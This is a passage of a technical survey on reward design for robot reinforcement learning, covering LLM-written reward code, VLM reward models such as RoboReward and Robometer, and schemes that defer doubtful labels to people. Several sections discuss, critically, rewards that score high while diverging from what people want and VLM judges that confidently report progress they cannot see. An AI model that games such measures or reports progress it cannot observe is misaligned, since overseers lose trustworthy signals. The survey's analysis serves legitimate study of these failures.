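Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated tasks against rewards written by experts, the researchers who had designed the tasks. Training used the same settings for both, and those settings suited the expert rewards. The paper's best-known result is that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks. That figure appears to include ties, because Eureka equalled or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the other, which makes 24 of 29.

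In Text2Reward, rewards written by GPT-4 roughly matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks in success rate and learning speed. On one door-opening task, the generated code left out the last stage of the expert's reward, steadying the door, and the robot learned more easily. Success rate does not measure whether a person would mind the omission of that stage.

Later systems mainly improve the search. Eureka builds each round on the single best program, so it can lose a good idea that first appeared in a weak one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the programs in a tree. It extends branches that have scored well or been explored little, and can combine terms from different branches. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms rather than whole programs. It favours terms whose values rise along with the robot's performance,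 and returns to the previous set of terms when every new version does badly.

Both papers report results for seven tasks on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the benchmark's own measure and 1 is the result of training with the expert-written reward. The last column below averages the published scores for every task except opening a cabinet.

| Method | Language model | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
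|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Eureka | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.29 | 1.56 |

The cabinet task has such a large effect because the expert-written reward barely worked on it, scoring 0.11 compared with 0.04 for the benchmark's own measure. MLREF's near-perfect 0.997 therefore counts as about 14 times the expert level. Without this task, MLREF falls slightly behind Eureka, although all three methods still beat the expert-written rewards with the two stronger models. Liu and colleagues took the experts' scores from Gao and colleagues instead of rerunning those rewards, so differences in training could affect the bottom three rows.

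The choice of language model can matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, with the older GPT-4o, MLREF kept 41% of its performance on average across three tasks. Its score on a bottle-cap task fell from 0.99 to 0.04. When they removed the store of terms instead, MLREF kept 73% of its performance. None of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026.

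Results are weaker on harder two-handed tasks. Gao and colleagues found that Eureka with GPT-4o-mini reached less than half the experts' success rate on three of them, including block stacking. RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the experts on all three. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average success on ten two-handed tasks was 71% for MLREF, 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, and the best method stacked the blocks in only 31% of attempts.

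All of these comparisons with experts used the simulator's measure, and no people judged the robots. In Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF, that measure also guided the search, so the language model was optimising for the same measure used in the comparisons.

### Comments and preferences from people

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) objects to Eureka's reliance on a fitness function because anyone who can write a good measure of behaviour could probably write a good reward too. The objection is stronger for driving a car well, where even the measure of success is hard to write, than for stacking bricks, where success is easy to define but a good training reward is not.

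People can fill this gap by commenting on what the robot learned. In one Eureka experiment, a person taught a simulated humanoid to run by giving comments in everyday language instead of using the automatic reflection. Twenty students from outside the project then watched this robot and the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, in random order. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily. The fitness function measured speed, so the robot that most students liked less scored higher. The students did not see a robot trained on an expert-written reward.

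Xie and colleagues also used comments, which they wrote themselves after watching videos. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from a worked example, but helped less when it had started without one. When they asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it ended up on its back. They commented on which way up its body should be, and the next version corrected the problem. They also taught simulated robots six movements, such as flips and waving a leg, for which no expert had written a reward. Xie and colleagues, who had built the system, judged the results themselves by watching 100 rollouts of each movement, and counted success rates of 94% to 100%.

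In REvolve, people give preferences as well as comments. They watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, choose the better one and tick boxes to show what was good or needs work. REvolve turns their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and these replace the fitness function. GPT-4 Turbo then changes individual terms in a reward program or combines terms from two highly rated ones. Hazra and colleagues tested this on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand, and report better results than with Eureka.

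*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) needed fewer human answers. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six reward programs, the simulator trains a policy on each, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The person then chooses the best of the five round winners. The researchers count 49 comparisons in total. The language model receives the best and worst programs and a record of how their reward terms changed during training, but no fitness score.

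With a scripted teacher, ICPL matched or outperformed ordinary preference learning using less than a thirtieth of the comparisons. However, each answer takes much more computing, because the teacher compares fully trained robots rather than clips a second or two long. Yu, Tan and colleagues then repeated the tasks with real people and GPT-4o, and the method still worked even though people chose much less consistently than the script. The volunteers also guided a humanoid to "jump like a real human", a task with no obvious formula, and it learned to bend both legs and jump steadily.

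### What code does well and where it struggles

A person can read a reward program and find a fault like the one in the `lift` term before any robot trains on it. The program also gives the same reward for the same positions and speeds, whereas a VLM may give the same picture two different scores. A consistent reward can still be wrong, as when a program ignores the cup's angle and repeats the same mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues note that reliability depends on whether the code and the measured quantities capture the goal.

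Reward code also needs numerical inputs, such as the positions of objects. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to write a function that measures progress. Its prompt supplies the exact positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, and defines success as the object being close enough to its target. To use their simulator-trained policy on a real arm, Xie and colleagues had to estimate cube positions with a depth camera and a program that separates objects in an image. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues used a similar set-up for pushing and grasping objects, with a printed marker to locate the table.

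Cloth is harder to describe with a few numbers than a cube is. Wang and colleagues point out that a program for folding cloth has to track many points, and the relevant points can change from one fold to the next. Spilled water is just as hard to describe, because it has no single position or shape.

Style is difficult for a different reason. A simulator can provide every joint angle of a walking robot, but someone still has to specify which combinations look good. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of an instruction that is hard to describe in words, and suggest showing the system a video instead.

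## The case for training the teacher on robot data

Researchers can train a VLM on examples of good and bad robot behaviour, as Lee and colleagues did, instead of prompting a general VLM or using a model to write reward code. The trained model still takes an instruction and a video, so one model can in principle evaluate robot behaviour on many tasks. Such examples are hard to find because most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations and few come with a score.

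### Success detectors trained on human labels

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a VLM to predict human labels of task success in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. Human raters watched recordings and marked the point at which the task succeeded, and the researchers used these marks to label each clip as a success or failure. They then fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on the labelled clips. They trained the layers that process images and left the language layers unchanged.

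The researchers compared Flamingo with detectors that engineers had designed separately for each setting. They wanted to know whether Flamingo would handle new instructions and visual changes better, without a new design each time, but did not necessarily expect it to do better on familiar tasks. They still fine-tuned a separate Flamingo for each setting, whereas more recent projects aim for one model that can judge many robots.

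### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues built such a model from two collections of real-robot videos. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories and 22 types of robot. The researchers took up to 1,200 episodes from each of its datasets and gave them all the top score, since demonstrations are meant to succeed. The other collection, RoboArena, contains trials of robot policies on one type of arm, including many natural failures. People wrote the tasks and scored each trial from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted these scores to a 1-to-5 scale.

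On that scale, 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small change, 3 good progress with one or more major requirements unmet, 4 one minor requirement unmet, and 5 a completed task. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale, and simulated robots learned about equally fast from either.

A model trained only on top scores could learn to answer 5 every time. Lee and colleagues therefore made failures out of the successful videos by changing the instruction:

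1. Qwen3, a language model, corrects spelling and grammar in the original instruction.
2. GPT-5 mini, a VLM from August 2025, looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. GPT-5 mini plans new tasks that the same video would complete only in part or not at all, one for each score from 1 to 4.
4. Qwen3 writes an instruction for each planned task.
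5. GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the scores do not fit, in which case the program tries again.

For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot scores a 5 if the instruction was to do that. The same video gets partial credit if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, and a 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot. A model that ignores the instruction cannot score all three cases correctly.

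The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. A recording that stops while the cup is still in the air becomes an example of partial progress. The program makes early, middle and late cuts, and GPT-5 mini checks the scores.

GPT-5 mini, a general model, can help correct the weaknesses of general models because its task here is easier than that of a teacher in a training loop. It starts with a video known to show a success and can take several steps over each example, and the program can discard doubtful cases. Lee and colleagues describe the process as too slow to run while a robot is learning, so they use its labels to train a smaller model that answers in one step. The smaller model can still inherit GPT-5 mini's mistakes.

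The training set has 45,072 episodes, of which 7,337 (16%) are RoboArena trials with human scores. People checked only the test set, not the automatically generated training labels, and one person reviewed each example. The reviewers could see GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting a label, which may have made them more likely to agree. The researchers discarded the examples that reviewers rejected, leaving 2,831 episodes in the test set.

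Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the training set. Unlike Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, they left the image encoder unchanged and trained the layers that combine images with language. Training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's mean absolute error on the test set from 0.892 to 0.665 points. The error fell less on the RoboArena trials, from 0.847 to 0.768.

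### Robometer: learning from comparisons

Robots produce plenty of real failures, but these are hard to score. Suppose a robot that is supposed to put a cup on a plate lifts the cup, drops it and is reaching for it again when the recording ends. One person might call that 20% progress and another 40%, but both would rank it below a recording that ends with the cup on the plate. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method on such comparisons.

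Their training set has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The total counts each pairing of a video with an instruction, so one attempt can appear several times. For instance, 34,098 long recordings from one source became 216,911 trajectories after the researchers included the recordings' sub-tasks. About 140,000 trajectories (13%) come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated.

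Robometer is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that takes eight frames from each of one or two videos. It estimates progress and the chance of success at each frame of the first video. Given two videos, it also estimates the probability that the first one is better. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

total loss = progress loss + comparison loss + success loss

The progress loss uses elapsed time as its label. Frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames has a target of t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and gives each bin a probability. The loss is

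progress loss = −(1/T) · Σ_t Σ_i q_{t,i} · ln p_{t,i}

Here p_{t,i} is the probability that the model gives to bin i at frame t, and q_{t,i} is the target. A target between two bins is split between them. If the target falls exactly on one bin, the loss for that frame is 0.22 when the model gives that bin a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 when it gives a probability of 0.1. In use, Robometer turns the ten probabilities into a single progress score by taking their weighted average.

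The comparison loss needs only to know which video is better:

comparison loss = −[y · ln P + (1 − y) · ln(1 − P)]

P is the model's probability that the first video is better, and y is 1 if it is better and 0 otherwise. The success loss has the same form, applied to whether the task is complete at each frame.

The comparison loss is the same penalty as in the Bradley–Terry method, except that Robometer processes both videos together instead of scoring each separately.

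The program creates the pairs in three ways:

- **Different results:** It pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, such as a demonstration with a failure.
- **Different tasks:** It pairs videos of two tasks and gives the model one of the instructions. The video that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0.
- **Rewound video:** It plays part of a successful video backwards, so the cup seems to leave the plate again. The normal version wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.

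An ordinary failed attempt can therefore contribute to training without a progress score. The comparison loss does not determine whether the dropped cup should score 0.2 or 0.4, but it trains the same network as the progress loss, so learning to distinguish failures from successes can also improve the progress scores. Comparisons also let the researchers use recordings that would give misleading progress targets because they continue for varying lengths of time after the task is finished.

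Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested these ideas on new recordings from six robot set-ups that were not in the training data. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.

| Training method | Order of different attempts (τ) | Correlation with time in successful videos |
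|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The last column barely changes, because even the progress-only model gives rising scores to successful videos. Its weakness shows only when it has to rank a failure against a success, so a test that uses only successful demonstrations would miss it.

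General training still matters. When the researchers trained a 500-million-parameter network that did not start from a pretrained VLM, τ fell to 0.01. A modest amount of robot data was also not enough to turn a general model into a good judge. After fine-tuning on about 11,000 recordings of successes and failures from another dataset, Qwen3-VL reached a τ of only 0.10 on that dataset, while Robometer reached 0.44 with no extra training and 0.80 after the same fine-tuning.

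### Robometer against a prompted general model

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also compared Robometer with GPT-5-mini, prompted in the style of RL-VLM-F. GPT-5-mini received only the final frame of each attempt, while Robometer received frames from throughout both videos. For each kind of comparison, they drew 500 pairs from each of the six set-ups.

| Pairs | GPT-5-mini, final frames | Robometer, videos |
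|---|---|---|
| Attempts of different quality | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Attempts at different tasks | 65.1% | 97.6% |

GPT-5-mini was therefore close to guessing when it had to judge quality. But the gap may not come from robot training alone, because the robot-trained model saw the whole video and GPT-5-mini saw only final frames, which may not show that the robot dropped the cup on the way. The prompt also allowed GPT-5-mini to say that it saw no difference, an answer that cannot match the correct order. The 3,000 comparisons in each row do not come from 3,000 independent attempts. One set-up has only 24 videos, which can form 276 different pairs. The comparison also does not show how the stronger general models of late 2026 would do with full videos.

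Robometer also worked as a teacher on a real arm. A general-purpose robot policy moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of training with Robometer's scores and success verdicts, the rate rose to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

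Some of Robometer's advantage comes from its larger dataset. When trained on RoboReward's data alone, it ordered attempts only slightly better than the RoboReward model of the same size, with a τ of 0.55 compared with 0.50. Training on the full dataset raised its τ to 0.64. Combining scores with comparisons can create contradictions, and *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a way to correct scores that conflict with the preferred order.

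### Other sources of training labels

ReWiND, from 2025, introduced the rewinding method that Robometer borrows. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe ReWiND as training a small network on top of fixed image and language encoders. The network learns to predict rising progress for demonstrations and falling progress for rewound ones.

Robo-Dopamine, also from 2025, estimates the change in progress between two moments, called a "hop", and adds up the hops to get total progress. According to Zhang and colleagues, people mark a few keyframes, such as the moment of grasping, and a program fills in the progress between them. The model normally also needs a picture of the goal. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested it without one, so the τ of 0.45 they report may understate its ability.

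In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B without any human reward labels. One estimates progress, another compares two frames, and the third decides whether the task is complete. The training data come from 24 collections of robot, human and simulated videos. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each episode and labelled each frame from 0 to 1 by its position in time.

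| Model | Main input besides the instruction | Source of the training labels | Share of labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | One video | Human scores, assumed successes and generated failures | 16% |
| Robometer | One or two videos | Mostly elapsed time and automatic comparisons | Under 2%, plus end points for each source |
| ReWiND | One video | Elapsed time and rewinding | No scores from people |
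| Robo-Dopamine | Images of the start, the goal and two moments | Progress filled in between keyframes | People mark the keyframes |
| Large Reward Models | One or two frames, sometimes with the first frame | Elapsed time | None |

The percentages are the share of episodes or trajectories with human scores. People also recorded most of the demonstrations, so "None" in the last column does not mean a model learned without human work.

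The results for Large Reward Models give mixed support for training on time labels. After training, the progress model's mean absolute error fell from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, a model that always answered 0.5 would have an error of about 0.27. Accuracy on success verdicts barely changed, from 69.2% before training to 69.4% after.

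The progress scores were more useful when Wu, Yuan and colleagues used them to choose which rollouts a real robot should imitate. In 60 trials per task, scores from the original Qwen3-VL reduced success from 47% to 18% on opening a drawer and from 43% to 32% on stacking a can on a cube, while scores from the trained model raised it to 62% and 55%. The trained model also did better on putting a toy giraffe in a bowl. Training on robot data made the teacher more dependable across the tasks, although the original model did better on pulling a tissue from a box, raising success from 8% to 95%, compared with 88% for the trained one.

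In simulation, the differences were much smaller. Starting from a policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time, training with the progress model raised success to 58.9%, compared with 57.4% for Robometer and 53.4% for RoboReward. Using Qwen3-VL without further training, only to detect whether the task was complete, gave 57.6%. Even the simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, which made the teachers hard to distinguish. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so gaps of a point or two may be chance. The test also required a score every ten steps, whereas RoboReward was trained to score complete episodes.

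### What human labels add

Elapsed time is a crude measure of progress. A progress label based on it keeps rising while the robot pauses, and is the same whether the robot's grip on a cup is firm or about to slip. Zhang and colleagues list grasp stability, acceptable contact and unstated preferences among the things that elapsed time doesn't capture. People can judge these things, but their detailed labels are subjective and expensive, especially for long tasks that a robot can do in several ways.

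In a study with five annotators in *ARM* (2026), labelling progress by marking the boundaries between sub-tasks produced 100 samples in an eight-hour shift. A simpler method, in which annotators marked only whether the robot was moving forward, standing still or going backward, produced 250. An automatic version labelled more than 400,000 in the same time. At 250 a shift, labelling a training set the size of RoboReward's would take about 180 shifts if each episode took as long as one sample.

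An experiment by Lee and colleagues offers some evidence of how useful human scores are, although it varied the automatic labels and kept the human ones. They trained the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model on three versions of the data.

| Training data | Error on the whole test set | Error on RoboArena trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
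| Without any generated failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on generated failures made a large difference overall but almost none on RoboArena, where robots failed naturally and people scored the trials. For that robot, the human-scored trials and ordinary demonstrations were enough. For the other robots, the same automatic process produced the failures in both the training and test sets. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from this similarity rather than from better recognition of real failures.

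The new recordings collected by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues help separate these explanations because they contain real failures on several robots. On these recordings, RoboReward-4B had a τ of 0.50, compared with 0.19 for GVL with GPT-5-mini and 0.13 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B. A model trained mostly on automatic labels can therefore rank real failures better than these prompted models. The result does not show how much better the model would be with more human scores.

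A little human work can also improve a large number of automatic labels. People who record demonstrations often let the camera run after the task is finished, so the last frames show no further progress. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source and marked where the task ended. This took about two minutes per source, and they used the marks to set the end point for every recording from that source. In one source, the task was usually complete after 70% of the video.

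People still do much more of the labelling when the judgment is harder. For *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with robotics experience judged about 2,000 AI-generated robot videos on physical realism and on whether they followed the instruction. GPT-6 Astra then explained the faults the annotators had found, and people checked its explanations. The project produced more than 12,000 human ratings for training and testing a reward model. The videos are not recordings of real robots, but GPT-6 Astra's role is an example of how a recent general model can assist human labellers without replacing their judgments.

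*CLIFT* (2026), a project on training humanoid robots, relies less on people. A VLM proposes several rewards, and one expert compares pairs of robot attempts shown side by side from three cameras. The expert's preferences determine which rewards to keep, and those rewards supply the step-by-step labels for a single reward model covering all the tasks.

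## The case for sharing the work with people

Researchers who favour sharing the work let a model label the clear comparisons and send a person the pairs where the model is likely to be wrong. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that cheaper, quicker judgments tend to be weaker evidence that the robot did the task. Sharing is meant to get human-quality labels for the pairs that need them without the expense of having people label every pair.

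### How much deferral can gain

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and a program passes 30 of the 100 to a person who is right 95% of the time. If the model is right on 90% of the 70 pairs it keeps, it supplies 63 correct labels and the person supplies 28.5, for a total of 91.5%. If the model's confidence has nothing to do with its errors, it is right on only 80% of the pairs it keeps, and the total is 56 + 28.5, or 84.5%. In general,

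accuracy with deferral = a + d · (h − a_d)

Here a is the model's accuracy on all pairs, d is the share of pairs passed to a person, h is the person's accuracy on those pairs, and a_d is the accuracy the model would have had on them. For a given d and h, the person improves accuracy most when a_d is lowest.

| Model's confidence | Model's accuracy on pairs it keeps | Model's accuracy on pairs it passes on | Total with the person |
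|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out every error | 100% | 33% | 98.5% |
| Picks out many errors | 90% | 57% | 91.5% |
| Unrelated to errors | 80% | 80% | 84.5% |
| Higher on errors | 75% | 92% | 81.0% |

In the last row, the person does 30% of the work and accuracy rises by one point. Deferring to the person fails where the model is confidently wrong, because the person never sees those pairs. For example, if a model confidently prefers unsafe behaviour that people would reject, extra human time on the pairs it is unsure about will not correct it.

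The person's assumed 95% accuracy may also be too high, since pairs that are hard for a model can be hard for people too. In *R³* (2026), three annotators and three VLMs scored 100 written responses from a model learning to reason about robot tasks. On average, each annotator matched the annotators' majority score on 94.7 responses, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matched it on 90. All of Qwen's mismatches were between scores of 0 and 0.25, on cases that the annotators also found ambiguous. If the person in the example were right on only 80% of the doubtful pairs, the total would fall from 91.5% to 87%.

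### PrefVLM: checking labels against the reward model

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, added deferral to PEBBLE, a 2021 version of the preference-learning loop. Despite its name, their method, PrefVLM, uses LIV, a matching model like CLIP, and not a VLM that answers in text. It works as follows:

1. The program picks pairs of 50-step clips from the robot's stored experience. LIV scores how well each image matches the task description, and the clip with the higher total gets the preference.
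2. The program looks up P, the probability that the current reward model gives to LIV's choice, and calculates the usual training penalty, −ln P, which is high when the two disagree.
3. If the penalty is below a lower threshold, the program treats the label as clean and trains on it.
4. If the penalty is above 6.9, meaning that P is less than one in a thousand, the program assumes that LIV was wrong and reverses the label.
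5. A person labels a random sample of the pairs in between, until the budget runs out.
6. The person's answers train the reward model and two small networks added on top of LIV, one for images and one for text. The image network also learns to predict which action took the robot from one image to the next.
7. The robot trains on the updated reward and collects new experience.

The sorting relies on a finding from research on noisy labels, that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. A label that still has a high penalty is therefore suspect. The lower threshold is

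threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + β·s

where ρ is the largest penalty among the labels accepted last time, s is the standard deviation of the penalties, and α is 0.5. The factor β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ at 0.5 and s at 0.3, for instance, the threshold would fall from 1.84 to 1.24. The program would at first accept any label with a P above 16%, and later only those above 29%. It is lenient early on because the robot's behaviour, and with it the data, is still changing quickly.

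Ghosh and colleagues tested PrefVLM on five Meta-World tasks: opening a door, opening and closing a drawer, and opening and closing a window. With 1,000 human labels, PrefVLM matched the success rate of PEBBLE with 2,000. It needed 500 when it used a copy of LIV already adapted to a related task.

The robot did worse with a version of PrefVLM that sent random pairs to the person and trained on all of LIV's labels than with full PrefVLM, but better than with PEBBLE given the same number of human labels. Because this version also dropped the filter on LIV's labels, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing doubtful pairs.

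Filtering without human labels brought no significant improvement. A reward model trained on LIV's mistakes learns to give those mistakes a high probability, so they pass the filter as clean labels. Training has to begin with at least some reliable labels, which is why PrefVLM starts with 250 from humans.

### ROVED: the same idea with larger budgets

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further and renames it ROVED. The embeddings are the vectors that a matching model such as LIV produces. ROVED keeps the steps above but lets LIV label a pair as a tie. The "oracle" is the more reliable teacher, which can be a person or a large VLM. Every 3,000 steps, the program samples 128 pairs and passes up to 32 doubtful ones to the oracle. The reward model trains on 30,000 labels in total, including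 the oracle's.

The tests covered eight Meta-World tasks, including closing a door, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. To set the label budgets, the researchers looked for the fewest labels that gave PEBBLE a success rate above 50%, so a robot could match PEBBLE without mastering the task. The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) gives the number of oracle labels for four of the tasks.

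| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE with similar success | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |
| Press a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 63% |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

ROVED needed only 2,500 labels to match PEBBLE on the drawer task when it started from a copy of LIV adapted to opening a door. When LIV was not adapted, the success rate rose and then fell, because LIV's labels became less accurate as the robot's behaviour changed.

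ROVED also worked with Gemini-Pro-1.5, a 2024 model, as the oracle. It matched or outperformed RL-VLM-F with 10,000 Gemini labels instead of 20,000. A Gemini query took about 5 seconds and a LIV query less than a hundredth of a second, so needing 10,000 fewer Gemini labels saved about 14 hours per training run.

### Who the "human" was

The PrefVLM paper refers to human feedback throughout, but neither paper describes recruiting anyone to give it. The teacher seems to have been scripted, given the number of labels used. Five PEBBLE runs on the drawer task with 25,000 labels each require 125,000 answers. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer, so one baseline on one task would take 104 to 174 hours of non-stop judging.

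The reported savings are therefore best read as savings in queries to the simulator's true reward. The script that answers these queries is as accurate on near-ties as on obvious cases, but a person who receives only the doubtful pairs would probably label them more slowly and less accurately than a random sample. Halving the number of labels may therefore save less than half of the person's time.

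### Estimating when the model is wrong

The reward model's penalty is a convenient signal because the program already calculates it. Its weakness is that the reward model can learn the teacher's errors, as the filter-only test showed.

Another approach is to fit several reward models to the same labels and look for pairs on which they disagree. In SPEAR, Wu and colleagues tested this as a way to choose which pairs to send to a VLM, using a program that imitated the abstentions and errors of five open VLMs. On the drawer task, choosing the pairs with the most disagreement gave 21% success, compared with 14% for random pairs. Choosing pairs the VLM could probably answer gave 70%, and combining the two criteria gave 81%. Disagreement alone did badly because it often picked pairs that the VLM could not tell apart. A shared system would give those pairs to a person, who may not see a difference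 either.

How different two images look is a good clue to whether a VLM will compare them correctly. Wu and colleagues showed the five VLMs pairs of images from the same demonstration. For images one to five frames apart, the VLMs abstained on 76% of pairs and were right on 61.5% of the rest. For images more than 30 frames apart, they abstained on 28% and were right on 99.7% of the rest. These conditions were favourable, because the later image in a good demonstration nearly always shows more progress, and the test had no pairs in which a robot had neatly put the wrong object on the plate.

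Disagreement between VLMs can expose an error only if the models make different mistakes. Some robot failure detectors make mostly different errors, but models can also fail in the same way. In their November 2026 benchmark, Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. None had a way to report that the camera view was insufficient. When the view showed nothing of the task, most of the evaluators that compared two images at a time still reported progress. A program that looked for disagreement among these evaluators would often find none and keep their labels.

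The VLM's own confidence is the most obvious signal. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, measured it by a stated score from 0 to 100, the probability of the chosen answer, and how often the same answer came back in five runs. They prompted six open VLMs, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, to explain why a simulated robot arm had failed. On failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B always gave a confidence score of 50, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

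From images alone, no model identified the causes of failed grasps better than always guessing the most common cause. Four of the six did better when they received the robot's force readings as text, but confidence was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Llama-3.2-11B's answers were more consistent across repeated samples when they were wrong (a correlation of −0.55 between consistency and correctness). The exception was Pixtral-12B's answer probability, which had a correlation of +0.50 with correctness. Using it to decide when to ask a person gave 56% of the benefit of asking about exactly the episodes that Pixtral got wrong. These were small models tested on about 35 episodes per type of failure, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

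Confidence can also be useful in one model and not in another. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three VLMs on six measures of how well confidence tracked correctness. Qwen came first on all six and InternVL last.

Work on language models that judge text offers a way to choose the cut-off. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) calibrates a confidence threshold so that the labels above it agree with most human annotators at a guaranteed rate, and passes the remaining cases to other models. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration sample, but a robot in training keeps producing new behaviour, so someone would have to repeat the calibration. A person could check 100 random pairs from those the model kept. This would usually be enough to tell an accuracy of 90% from one of 80%, since the standard error is 3 to 4 points,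 and it would also reveal some of the confident mistakes.

### When a question is worth its cost

Even a perfect estimate of p, the chance that the model is right, does not settle when to ask. Pathak and Krishna give a rule for a robot that has failed and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The expected costs are

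acting = p + 11·(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking = 3 + 0.80·1 + 0.15·(11 − 10p) + 0.05·11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting cost the same when the robot is right 59% of the time (p = 0.59). A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7.0. At 80%, it should act, because acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. If a question costs 10 units, asking is never worthwhile.

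None of the six VLMs adjusted properly when the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10. Qwen asked every time, while Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when that cost was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy rather than its confidence. Still, four models that had been no better than guessing the most common cause reached 70% to 81% accuracy after asking. The answers again came from a script rather than a real person. When they hinted at the cause in everyday language instead of using the words on the model's list, Qwen's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%.

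A simple classifier identified the cause of failed grasps from force readings 99% of the time, while the best image classifier reached 55%. A person watching the video may therefore not be the best source of help with these failures either.

### Tests with real people

Several 2026 projects did involve real people, but they divided the work differently from PrefVLM and ROVED. Two of them chose better questions for people instead of splitting the questions between people and a model. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) aimed comparisons at the features of a task that a person's earlier teaching had left unclear, and told the person which features to look at. In its user study, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered six comparisons per task and found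 CRED's questions less mentally demanding than those from two alternative methods.

In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava et al., 2026), people supplied the goals in their own words, and AI models turned them into reward code. The robots succeeded 87% of the time on average, and human satisfaction was 86% across 116 preferences.

Data labelling comes closer to deferral. In *WorldPhy*, annotators looked at a video again whenever GPT-6 Astra could not explain a fault they had marked, so the extra human time went to videos where they and the model disagreed. *RoboAtom* (2026) used Gemini 3.6 Flash to draft descriptions of a robot's actions and Qwen3-VL-235B to flag inconsistencies. People still reviewed the original videos and made the final corrections, at a cost of about $100 per hour of video.

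## How often models and people prefer the same robot behaviour

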